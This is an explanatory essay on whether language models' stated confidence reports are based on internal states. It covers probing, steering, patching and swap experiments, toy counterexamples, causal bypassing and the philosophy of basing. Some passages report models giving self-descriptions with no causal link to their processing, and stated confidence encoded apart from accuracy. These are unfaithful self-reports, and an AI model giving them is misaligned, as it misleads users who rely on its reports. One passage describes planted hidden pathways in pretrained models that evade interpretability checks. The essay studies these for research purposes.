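# Whether a confidence report is based on an internal state or only influenced by it

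## What the two claims say and how internal states are tested

Verbal confidence is a stated number or phrase that expresses how likely one's own answer is to be correct. People give it in conversation and in psychology experiments. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, give it when prompted. For many users it is the only available measure of certainty, because most commercial models do not reveal their internal probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied where inside the model such reports come from. Their main prompt gives a model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then lists ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (a probability of 0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

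Suppose a researcher asks a model, "What is the name for a hare's nest?" The model correctly answers "form" and reports its confidence as "Highly likely", the phrase for 0.8 to 0.9. The researcher then runs the same prompt again, but overwrites one small piece of the model's internal activity partway through the computation. This time the model reports "Unlikely", the phrase for 0.3 to 0.4.

The researcher has learned that overwriting the state can affect the report. One changed report does not establish that the state held the model's confidence, or that the model had been computing its report from that state. For example, the overwritten activity might have carried the answer "form" itself, in which case the model was rating a garbled answer. Similarly, heating the wiring of a car's fuel gauge can shift the needle, even though the needle's position normally depends on the fuel.

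### The influence claim and the basis claim

The influence claim is that changing the internal state changes the report in at least some conditions. The basis claim, which is stronger, is that in ordinary operation the system computes its report from the value the state carries.

A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let x be an input (here the question, the answer and the request for a rating), Z an internal state, and R the report. Z(x) and R(x) are the values that the state and the report take when nobody interferes. The expression do(Z = z), which comes from the theory of causal inference, means that someone sets Z to the value z by hand and lets everything after it run as usual. R(x; do(Z = z)) is then the report that results. The influence claim needs only this:

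R(x; do(Z = z)) ≠ R(x), for some input x and some value z.

One such case is enough. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a mathematical treatment of how to explain neural networks, uses a similarly weak definition of causal dependence. One variable depends on another if, for some fixed setting of everything else, two values of the second produce different values of the first. The value z need not be one that Z ever takes without intervention, and the effect may appear for only one prompt x among thousands.

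For the basis claim, the values have to come from ordinary cases, and the report has to follow them. In its strictest form, for any two ordinary inputs x and x′:

R(x; do(Z = Z(x′))) = R(x′).

Suppose a researcher keeps the question about the hare but gives Z the value it takes on another question, which the model rates "Unlikely". Under the basis claim, the report should become "Unlikely". Exchanging x and x′ in the equation shows that if the researcher instead changes the question but holds Z fixed, the report should not change, so the question's ordinary effect on the report must go through Z. When two ordinary inputs produce different reports, the basis claim therefore implies the influence claim (with z = Z(x′)), but the influence claim does not imply the basis claim.

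Strict equality is too much to expect of a real network. A report may draw on Z together with other states, in which case the swapped-in value will move it only part of the way towards R(x′). Researchers therefore score such tests by degree. One common measure, which *PLOT* (2026) uses to locate variables inside networks, is the share of input pairs on which the altered network's output matches the output the hypothesis predicts. An identified set of components typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models.

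The equation can also hold trivially. A state immediately before the output completely determines it, so if a researcher picks that state as Z, the report will follow Z whatever the state represents. The basis claim is then true, but we learn very little from it. It becomes informative when Z comes earlier, before the model has settled on a word.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on such reports, for instance to decide which of a model's answers to check by hand. If the model computes its report from Z, the report should keep following Z on unfamiliar questions, as long as the same computation is running. If interfering with Z merely disrupts the report, there is no particular reason to expect the two to move together on new questions. Even if the report is computed from Z, Z may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also stress in *How to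 use and interpret activation patching* that experiments of this kind support conclusions only about the sorts of prompt the researcher tried. That the report will follow Z in new situations is therefore an inference from the mechanism until someone tests it there.

### Tokens, layers and positions

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, the open model from Google on which Kumaran and colleagues ran most of their experiments, has 62 of them. Each token position thus has its own running activity, which researchers call the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language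 Models*, write the step for position i at layer ℓ as

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ).

Here x is the running activity, not the whole input as above. The term a comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions, and m comes from a computation that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. In the confidence prompt, that token begins the confidence phrase. Kumaran and colleagues worded the ten phrases so that no two begin with the same token, which lets them identify the report from a single pass through the network.

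Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Activity at the line break after the answer "form" in the prompt can therefore depend on the question and the answer, but not on the instructions about confidence ratings, which come later. If a state at that line break carries information about confidence, the model computed it before the request for a rating.

The place where an experimenter intervenes is called a site. In a language model, a site is usually one token position at one layer, and Z will normally be the vector there. Researchers can record and overwrite every number in that vector exactly. Geiger and colleagues remark that nobody can measure and control brains, economies or the weather this precisely.

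### Six methods

Decoding tests whether information is present at a site, without intervening on the model. A researcher records the activity at the site on many inputs and trains a probe, usually a simple classifier or regression, to predict some quantity from it. Kumaran and colleagues did this on 3,000 trivia questions, using the activity at each site to predict both whether the answer was correct and how confident the model's report was.

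A successful probe establishes neither claim, because both concern what would happen to R if Z were different, and training a probe doesn't change Z. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes information that is available from information that has a causal role. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, allows that a carefully chosen probe can show that the rest of the network could use the information. That doesn't establish that the network does use it, and experiments show that it may not. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from a model's states, measured the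 effect on its word predictions, and found that a high probe score did not mean that the model was using the property. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence at several positions where their interventions did not change the report.

The other methods all interfere with the computation. In ablation, the researcher removes a state's case-specific content to see whether the report breaks down without it. This means overwriting the state with zeros or, preferably, with its average over many inputs, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Kumaran and colleagues warn that averaging confident and unconfident states does not produce a state of middling confidence, so there is no reason to expect the report to settle in the middle of the scale. A breakdown supports the influence claim, but an intact report is harder to interpret because some networks contain backup components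 that take over when the main one fails.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's activity as it runs and checks whether the report changes accordingly. Kumaran and colleagues obtained a direction for confidence, v, by averaging the activity at a site over 25 questions that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average over 25 that it had rated "No chance". The intervention replaces the activity h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Reversing the sign of v should push the report the other way. Raising and lowering a report in this controlled way is more informative than breaking it. However, h + αv may be a value that the state never takes in ordinary use, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, which does not by itself explain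 how the model produces the behaviour.

In patching, the researcher corrupts the input so that the normal report disappears, then runs the corrupted input again while restoring a single state from the undisturbed run. If the original report returns, that state was enough to bring it back. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, replaced the vectors for all the answer's tokens with averages, then put back the original activity at one position and one layer.

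Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that ablation and patching can give different results. If an output needs both components A and B, ablating either one destroys the output, but restoring only one after both are corrupted does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but ablating only one has no effect. A researcher who ran only one of the two experiments could therefore miss both components.

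A swap replaces the state with the one recorded on another case. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the second prompt but inserts, at one layer and position, the activity recorded on the first. If the model then continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activity carried the information that separates the two cases. (*PatchLens* calls this patching, and other papers call it an interchange intervention.) Applied to confidence, a swap carries out the left-hand side of the basis equation. The state comes from an ordinary case, and the researcher can see whether the report follows the value it had there, so a swap gives more direct evidence about the basis claim than an ablation does. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*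 (2023) draws this contrast for objects. Removing an object's representation tests whether it matters to the network, while replacing it with another object's tests what it signifies. But a swap also transplants everything else at the site, including traces of the other question, so it needs a comparison with swaps between questions that the model rated alike.

Attention blocking stops one position in a model from reading another, without directly changing the contents of either. Researchers set the attention from the first position to the second to zero over a range of layers and check whether the output changes. Geva and colleagues used the method to trace how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they stopped the final position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's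 original answer fell by up to 60%. For confidence reports, the method can help test the "by way of Z" part of the basis claim, because it can show whether the position that produces the report depends on reading the position that holds Z. A block that has no effect is weaker evidence, because the information may have crossed at an earlier layer, as Kumaran and colleagues caution, or travelled through other positions.

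## The view that changing the report is enough

On one view, steering alone can show that a confidence report is based on an internal state and not only influenced by it. The report is based on the state, it holds, if strengthening the state raises the reported confidence, weakening it lowers the reported confidence, and larger changes to the state produce larger changes in the report. The view requires reliable, graded effects, so a single altered report, like the one about the hare's nest, is not enough. The case for it draws on a theory of causation and two recent definitions of introspection in language models.

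### Causes as handles

Many philosophers and statisticians think of causes as handles on their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the core idea is that if C really is a cause of E, then changing C in the right way should be a way of changing E. A barometer illustrates the difference from mere correlation. Low atmospheric pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings on storms, so a low reading predicts a storm. Turning the needle by hand has no effect on the weather. In the notation used earlier,

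P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm).

A probe may predict a model's report from an internal state even if that state doesn't cause the report. Researchers can test for a causal effect by steering the state and seeing whether the report changes.

This works only if the change is precisely targeted. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set four conditions on an intervention that tests whether X affects Y. The intervention must be the only thing that determines X. It must not affect Y by a route that avoids X, and it must not be caused by anything that affects Y by a route that avoids X. It must also leave Y's other causes as they were. A drug trial breaks the second condition if patients recover because taking any pill encourages them. Steering can break it too, a problem known as causal bypassing.

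An intervention that meets the conditions replaces whatever normally sets X, but leaves the link from X to Y intact. This gives the view its best argument. Suppose that a report R depends on a state Z and on everything else, U, in the simplest possible way:

R = aZ + U.

Read causally, the equation means that raising Z by d raises the report by a × d, whatever caused the increase. Researchers can measure a by steering Z at several strengths. If a is well above zero and Z varies from question to question in ordinary use, then Z contributes to the ordinary differences between reports. An opponent who accepts the measurement but rejects this conclusion has to explain why Z would stop affecting the report when nobody is steering.

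The argument depends on graded effects because many things can change a quantity without controlling it. For example, unplugging a radio changes its volume, but only the knob can set the volume to any level the listener wants.

### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) present a similar idea in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this account lightweight because it drops immediacy and privileged access to one's own mind, two features that many philosophers ascribe to human introspection.

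Comșa and Shanahan's two examples show how much depends on the causal condition. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that the description most likely imitates what human writers say, with no relevant causal link to how the model produced the poem.

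The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro had no direct access to this setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high setting it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the model produced its report by reasoning about the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, although the model's judgements were not always right. They add that a model could assess its uncertainty similarly, by generating several answers to a question and checking how similar they are.

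*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard with four criteria. The first is accuracy. The second, grounding, requires that the description causally depend on the internal state it describes, so that it would change accordingly if the state were different. The third, internality, requires that the state influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The temperature example fails this criterion. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires that the model register a fact about its own state before reporting it, and not simply translate the state into words. Lindsey tested models by injecting concepts into their activity and does not claim to have shown the fourth criterion directly.

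Grounding is the criterion closest to the basis claim, and Lindsey states it purely as causal dependence. His example of what it excludes is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it was trained to say so. The description is true, but it was not based on any access to the model's own architecture. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the four criteria and likewise explains grounding by saying that changing the property would change the report. If that is what grounding means, a steering experiment tests for it directly. The word "accordingly" does make the criterion more demanding than the influence claim, which any change in the report would satisfy. To meet the criterion, the report has to change in the right direction and by a suitable amount, and researchers try to show this in steering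 studies.

### Steering stated confidence up and down

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three small open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their main prompt shows the model a problem and asks it to rate its confidence that it can solve the problem, from 0 to 100, without solving it. To get a wide range of ratings for each question, they used eleven versions of the prompt, ten of which had an extra note, such as an instruction to be very cautious. For each question, they took the model's average activity at a given layer when it gave ratings above 75 and subtracted the average when it gave ratings below 25. They averaged these differences over all suitable questions to get the steering direction. They then rescaled it to the average size of the model's activity at that layer, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector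 half that size.

The table gives the mean stated confidence at each strength for two of the four question sets, MATH (mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

| Model and questions | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MATH | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 24.0 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 77.5 | 82.2 | 92.6 |
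| Llama, MATH | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 38.7 | 40.8 | 49.3 | 51.8 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 85.9 |
| Qwen, MATH | 29.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

Llama's ratings on MATH come closest to a straight line. Qwen's ratings on TruthfulQA move by less than 12 points over the whole range. But across the three models and four sets of questions, the mean rating rises in 70 of the 72 steps from one strength to the next. The exceptions are Mistral's tie on MATH and a drop of 0.2 points for Qwen on a test of general knowledge.

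The direction also works on questions other than those used to find it. A vector built only from MATH moved Llama's mean confidence on trivia questions from 6.0 to 76.5. The unsteered average in that experiment was 24.2, against 48.1 for the same model and dataset in the main one, so it is safer to compare strengths within an experiment than across the two. Vectors from the original models also changed the ratings of versions further trained to follow instructions. Miao and Ungar could even use the strength like a volume knob, choosing a target rating for each question and looking up the strength that would produce it on average. When they set the targets with a probe that predicted the model's accuracy, Mistral's expected calibration error on MATH, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 35.1 to 3.3.

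They needed a separate probe because the models encoded their stated confidence separately from their information about accuracy. In Qwen, a probe on activity from a prompt that asked only for a solution predicted how often the model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction this probe used was nearly at right angles to the one that predicted stated confidence. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Removing ten directions that carried information about accuracy left the probe for stated confidence with 96 to 99% of its predictive power.

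This finding is compatible with the view that steering is enough, because a report can be grounded in an internal state that is itself inaccurate. But the finding also fits an interpretation less favorable to that view, in which the steering direction represents the rating the model is about to give and has little to do with any assessment of its chances. Orthogonality alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

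### A direction built without confidence reports

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used a different kind of data, conversations in which nobody rates their confidence. They were looking for a representation of value in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning how likely the current course of action is to succeed. They used another model to write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They then recorded Qwen3-8B's activity as it processed the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule. The value axis is the average activity after the token that satisfied the rule minus the average before it.

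They then showed Qwen3 each of 400 partial solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and asked ten times whether the answer was likely to be correct. Steering towards higher value made "yes" more frequent, and steering towards lower value made it rarer. When they inverted the question so that "yes" expressed doubt, the effect reversed, and steering towards higher value made "yes" rarer.

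Steering along the axis changed more than Qwen3's answers to questions about correctness. When steered towards higher value, Qwen3 interrupted its own solutions less often with phrases such as "Wait" and wrote code with fewer explanatory comments. A model that was more confident in its work might well do both. But Jiang and colleagues caution that the axis may include accidental features of the game they used to build it.

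### What the controls exclude

The simplest rival explanation is that pushing activity to unusual values damages the computation, which might then yield odd ratings. Damage could easily produce a sudden jump or a scatter of ratings, but it is a poor explanation for the steady climb in Llama's ratings on MATH. Damage might also make a model steadily less sure as the push grows, but we would not then expect reversing the push to make the model surer. Opposite effects in the two directions therefore rule out this kind of damage, which a dose-response curve in one direction does not.

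Another possibility is that steering of the same size in any direction would change the report, which researchers test with random directions of matched length. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and steered along a direction fitted to whether answers really were correct. Each unit of steering raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No" by 2.39 logits (token scores before conversion to probabilities). Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had essentially no effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) similarly reports a significant effect for a learned correctness direction, but changes of less than one percentage point for a random direction and an orthogonal one.

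A push in a random direction can change a model's behavior if it is strong enough. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), random directions had no effect on a model's refusals at moderate strength, but one of three partly broke them down once the push was larger than the model's own activity. A random direction may also overlap with a meaningful one by chance. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) steered models' ratings of moods, such as how happy or focused they were, and compared eight effects in two models with those of 20 random directions. Only four of the eight were larger than every random effect. Miao and Ungar report no random-direction control, although the pushes in their main experiment were up to three-quarters the size of the activity, and those they tried for the calibration method were up to twice its size. Their results are consistent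 across models and questions, which makes chance overlap unlikely, but a control would have shown how much of the effect is specific to their direction.

Steering might also promote particular words. A direction that favours "yes", or cheerful language in general, would raise apparent confidence on a yes-or-no question. The inverted question of Jiang and colleagues rules this out, because such a direction would have made "yes" more frequent under both wordings. Jang and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping which letter meant "correct". Steering raised the score of the correct response by 1.30 logits per unit when A meant "correct", but by only 0.46 when B did. If the effect is the sum of a part that follows the meaning and a part that favours the letter A, those parts are 0.88 and 0.42, so meaning accounts for about two-thirds of the effect in the first format. Miao and Ungar did not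 reverse their scale, for instance by asking how likely the model was to be wrong, so a direction that favoured large numbers would fit their table equally well.

### Directions built from reports

None of these controls addresses a problem with how researchers often choose the direction. If they subtract the activity behind low ratings from the activity behind high ratings, the result will contain whatever usually accompanies a high rating, including any preparation to say a high number. Steering along that direction should change the report regardless of what the report was originally based on. The same concern applies to the kind of direction that Kumaran and colleagues used, which came from questions rated "Almost certain" and "No chance".

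In the study by Miao and Ungar, the added notes make this worse. One tells the model to assume it is probably wrong and to rate most problems below 20. Another tells it to trust its reasoning. Miao and Ungar argue that comparing ratings within a single question controls for difficulty, topic and prompt framing. It controls for difficulty and topic, but the framing still varies between the high and low ratings of the same question. Their direction may therefore partly represent having been told to sound unsure, an instruction that ordinary prompts don't contain.

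This is the weak point in the argument from R = aZ + U. Steering measures a, but how much Z contributes to ordinary reports also depends on how much Z varies without steering. A model that normally answers 95 to every question could still be easy to steer. Llama's ratings on MATH rise by about 45 points per unit of steering strength. If its activity along the direction normally varied by only 0.05 units from one question to the next, that would account for about two points of difference in the ratings, and the rest would have to come from U.

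Defenders of this view can reply that the direction need not come from reports, and the value axis is their best example. Avoiding reports removes the circularity, but it does not show what ordinary reports track. Martorell and Bianchi built their directions for mood by instructing models to adopt contrasting personas, without using any ratings. Steering along these directions moved the ratings the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and mood. They take this as evidence of the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan require. But when they compared ratings with the models' internal activity at the moment of answering, without steering, only 9 of the 32 combinations had ratings that were associated most closely with the mood they were supposed to describe.

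## The view that influence leaves the basis open

On the opposing view, a steering experiment can succeed completely and still leave open what a report is normally based on. Martorell and Bianchi's mood ratings are some evidence for this, but the main argument doesn't depend on data. It uses simple hypothetical systems, where we know exactly how each report is produced and can compare that with what an experimenter would see.

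### Four systems with the same reports

Suppose a system answers trivia questions and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. It reports 90 when it answers that a hare's nest is called a "form", 90 when it names Paris as the capital of France, and 20 when it guesses the name of a small town's second mayor. An experimenter interferes with a site S inside the system, and the Paris answer provides a second high-confidence case for swaps. At least four designs would produce these ratings.

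The Gauge keeps its confidence at S, as the number 90 or 20, and reports whatever number is there: R = S.

The Switch uses S only to signal whether there is an answer to rate, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The system works out its confidence C elsewhere, and reports C when S is 1 and 0 when S is 0.

In the Leak, the site holds two numbers, S₁ and S₂. S₁ is 90 or 20, so a probe would find confidence there, but no later step uses it. S₂ is 0 on every ordinary question. The output step adds S₂ to C, a confidence value from elsewhere, so R = C + S₂. The experimenter's steering vector happens to change both S₁ and S₂.

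In the Check, S holds the answer itself. A later step tests whether the answer fits the question. For a question about a hare's nest, "form" fits and "Paris" does not. If the answer fits, the system reports C, the confidence it has worked out elsewhere for that question. Otherwise it reports 10.

The table shows the confidence report after each kind of interference. Deletion sets everything at the site to zero, and steering adds or subtracts a small amount. In a swap, the donor is the question that supplies the new content of S.

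| System | Delete S, high case | Steer up / down, high case | Low donor into high case | High donor into high case | High donor into low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without interference | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Gauge | 0 | 100 / 80 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Switch | 0 | 90 / 90 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Leak | 90 | 100 / 80 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Check | 10 | 90 / 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All four systems satisfy the influence claim, because in each, some value placed at the site changes the report. Only the Gauge also satisfies the basis claim, because only its report matches the donor's in every swap. For example, R(hare; do(S = S(mayor))) = R(mayor) = 20.

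The other systems would mislead someone who ran only one kind of test. Deletion makes the Switch look exactly like the Gauge, but only if the experimenter replaces S with zeros. Replacing S with its average over ordinary questions, which is 1, would make the Switch seem not to depend on S at all. Steering makes the Leak look exactly like the Gauge. The Check is more misleading, because a low donor lowers its report from 90 to 10, much as it would if S carried low confidence. The high-into-high swap shows the difference, because putting "Paris" into the hare's nest case also lowers the report to 10, although the system is just as sure of "Paris" as of "form". The high-into-low swap is useful because disruption could easily lower a report but is unlikely to raise one from 20 to exactly the donor's 90. Researchers have since run swaps on language models.

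A defender of steering could reply that neither the Switch nor the Leak is a fair counterexample. The Switch does not respond in a graded way, and steering the Leak breaks Woodward and Hitchcock's rule against routes that avoid the state. But a small change to the Switch removes both defences. Let the report be

R = S × C, with S = 1 on every ordinary question.

Raising S to 1.1 turns a report of 90 into 99, and lowering it to 0.8 gives 72. The whole effect passes through S, and the dose-response curve is a straight line. Yet S explains none of the difference between the hare and the mayor, because it is 1 for both. Similarly, a radio's volume knob controls the loudness, but if nobody touches it all evening, it isn't why one song is louder than the next.

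This is an extreme case of the weakness already noted in the argument from R = aZ + U. S always affects the report, but it varies only under steering. The Leak adds the possibility that the slope the experimenter measured came from something else that the steering vector changed.

### A system that passes every swap

In a fifth system, S encodes familiarity with the question on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.9 for the questions about the hare's nest and the capital of France, and 0.2 for the question about the mayor. The system computes its report as R = 100 × S.

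Deleting S gives a report of 0. Steering raises and lowers the report smoothly. A low donor in a high case gives 20, and a high donor gives 90 in either a high or a low case. These results match the Gauge's in every column.

The Familiarity system satisfies the basis claim because it computes its report from the value at S. But it never assesses its answer. If it had answered "burrow" to the question about the hare's nest, it would still have reported 90. No swap among these three questions can reveal this, because the Gauge would also be confident on the familiar ones. To distinguish the two systems, a researcher needs cases where familiarity does not match the quality of the answer, such as a familiar question with a wrong answer.

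A successful swap therefore shows that the report follows the value at S, but not what that value measures. Concluding that the report is based on the system's confidence in its answer, and not only that it is based on this state, requires further evidence about what information the transferred state carries.

### Hidden routes in real networks

Researchers have described routes similar to the Leak in neural networks, so it is less contrived than it may look. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction dormant if it could steer a model's output in the intended way but is about equally active on the two prompts the researcher is comparing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) introduces the broader idea of a hidden pathway, which is any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given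 context but becomes active and affects behaviour when someone intervenes.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted such pathways in pretrained language models to test whether standard methods would detect them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. One method Liu tested, distributed alignment search, optimises a choice of directions within a state so that swapping only those directions produces the expected answer. On a task about gender, with one type of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of the method's successes worked mainly through the planted pathways.

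Checking that the altered activity still resembles natural activity, as Kumaran and colleagues did for their interventions on confidence, worked poorly as a safeguard in Liu's tests. Distance from natural activity did worse than chance at identifying the successes that ran through a planted pathway on the gender task, and not much better than chance on any other task. Because Liu planted the pathways, the experiment shows how easily researchers could miss them, but not how common they are in ordinary models.

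The effect of steering also depends on how the experimenter chooses the vector. In the Leak, subtracting the activity for the mayor from the activity for the hare gives a vector that does not change S₂, because S₂ is 0 in both cases. Steering with that vector would do nothing. A vector optimised to change the report would probably include S₂, and a vector built from prompts with unusual instructions, such as Miao and Ungar's, might include it too. Swapping only part of a state carries a related risk, which the full swaps in the table avoid, because a mixture of two ordinary states may never occur in ordinary use.

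### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave the problem its name and argued that it affects a broad range of introspection experiments. They start from Lindsey's grounding criterion, which researchers usually test by changing an internal state and checking whether the report changes with it. Researchers hope that the intervention changes the state, which then changes the report. In causal bypassing, the intervention changes the state but also changes the report directly, without going through the state. In both cases the report is accurate and changes along with the state, so the usual test can't distinguish them.

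In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky economic choices that never described the behaviour in words, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Morris and Plunkett point out that the training may have had two separate effects, giving the models a taste for risk and the stored knowledge "I am risk-seeking". In that case, a model that lost its taste for risk would still report having one. Their simplest example is a vector for "bread" injected into a model. The model may say that it is thinking about bread only because the vector makes it talk about bread.

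The same doubt applies to confidence. If a vector built from ratings also makes high numbers more likely, it could raise both a model's internal estimate of its chances and its stated rating without either affecting the other.

Morris and Plunkett's remedy is to look for an intervention that alters the state but could not plausibly produce an accurate report except through that state. They thought Lindsey had found one. He injected vectors for concepts such as text in capital letters and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of an injection, so it seemed unable to produce the answer "yes" directly. They did not extend this reasoning to the model's success in naming the concept, which the vector could easily cause directly.

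A commenter on the post objected that a steered model might say "yes" as a way of bringing up the concept. The commenter compared the model to a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The play includes a scene in which the neuroscientist Penfield stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright can win the money by having the patient say yes and describe an aardvark. The playwright writes the "yes" because of the bet, and nobody has perceived anything. After this exchange, Morris and Plunkett added a note that even the yes-or-no question might not avoid the problem.

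*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes the same objection with a shorter analogy. It would be silly to ask someone whether they feel pain, pinch them, and count "ouch" as a yes. The essay also describes a follow-up by Lindsey, who changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming an injection, but the results were much the same. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, although the injection might still make the model more likely to say "yes" in some less obvious way.

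The remedy is harder to apply to confidence. A vector for capital letters has no obvious connection with the claim "I detect an injected thought", whereas almost any vector that represents high confidence could also promote confident words directly. Jiang and colleagues' value axis is a better candidate than most because they did not build it from confidence ratings. But no vector is guaranteed to affect only its target, and Morris and Plunkett accept that without such a guarantee, researchers must rely on intuitions about which routes are plausible. Interventions can be more precise when the target is a single neuron. In that setting, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) credit a model with faithful introspection only if it accurately reports both natural and artificially altered values (*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*).

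Ruling out bypassing would still not establish the basis claim. In the Switch and the Check, the interference reaches the report only through S, so there is no bypass. A perfectly precise intervention would confirm that S affects the report in both systems, but the report does not take its value from S in either one.

### Believing for a reason

Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the basing relation holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. A person can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri describes a juror who has followed the trial closely and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty, but ignores it and believes he is guilty because a coin came up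 heads.

Most accounts hold that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes it, but a reason can cause a belief without being its basis. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, he suddenly sees Sylvia and forms the belief that he sees her. This rattles him, he drops his tea, the tea scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

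The same difficulty arises for definitions of introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require a causal process that links the state to the report, and *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that deviant processes meeting this requirement are easy to invent. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing relation directly to language models. It argues that they can act correctly while giving a faulty explanation, in which case the explanation is not why they succeeded.

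One way to exclude Sylvia is to require that a reason cause the belief directly. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, bases this condition on Woodward's theory of causation, which also supplies the case for steering. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables under consideration stay fixed. If we hold the scalded leg fixed, changing Plantinga's belief about Sylvia doesn't change whether he believes that his leg hurts. McCain also requires that the reasons actually made a difference in the case at hand, and that they would be enough to sustain the belief if its other direct causes were removed.

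On this account, the reports of the Gauge and the Familiarity system are based on S. The Leak's report is not based on S₁, because changing S₁ while S₂ stays fixed has no effect. The account also makes S part of the basis of the Switch's report, unless we decide in advance that S is not a reason. This is odd, because S is the same for every question. It follows because S is a direct cause of the report, much as oxygen helps to cause a fire in one of McCain's examples, and neither S nor C can sustain a report of 90 without the other. Only the two together meet all three conditions.

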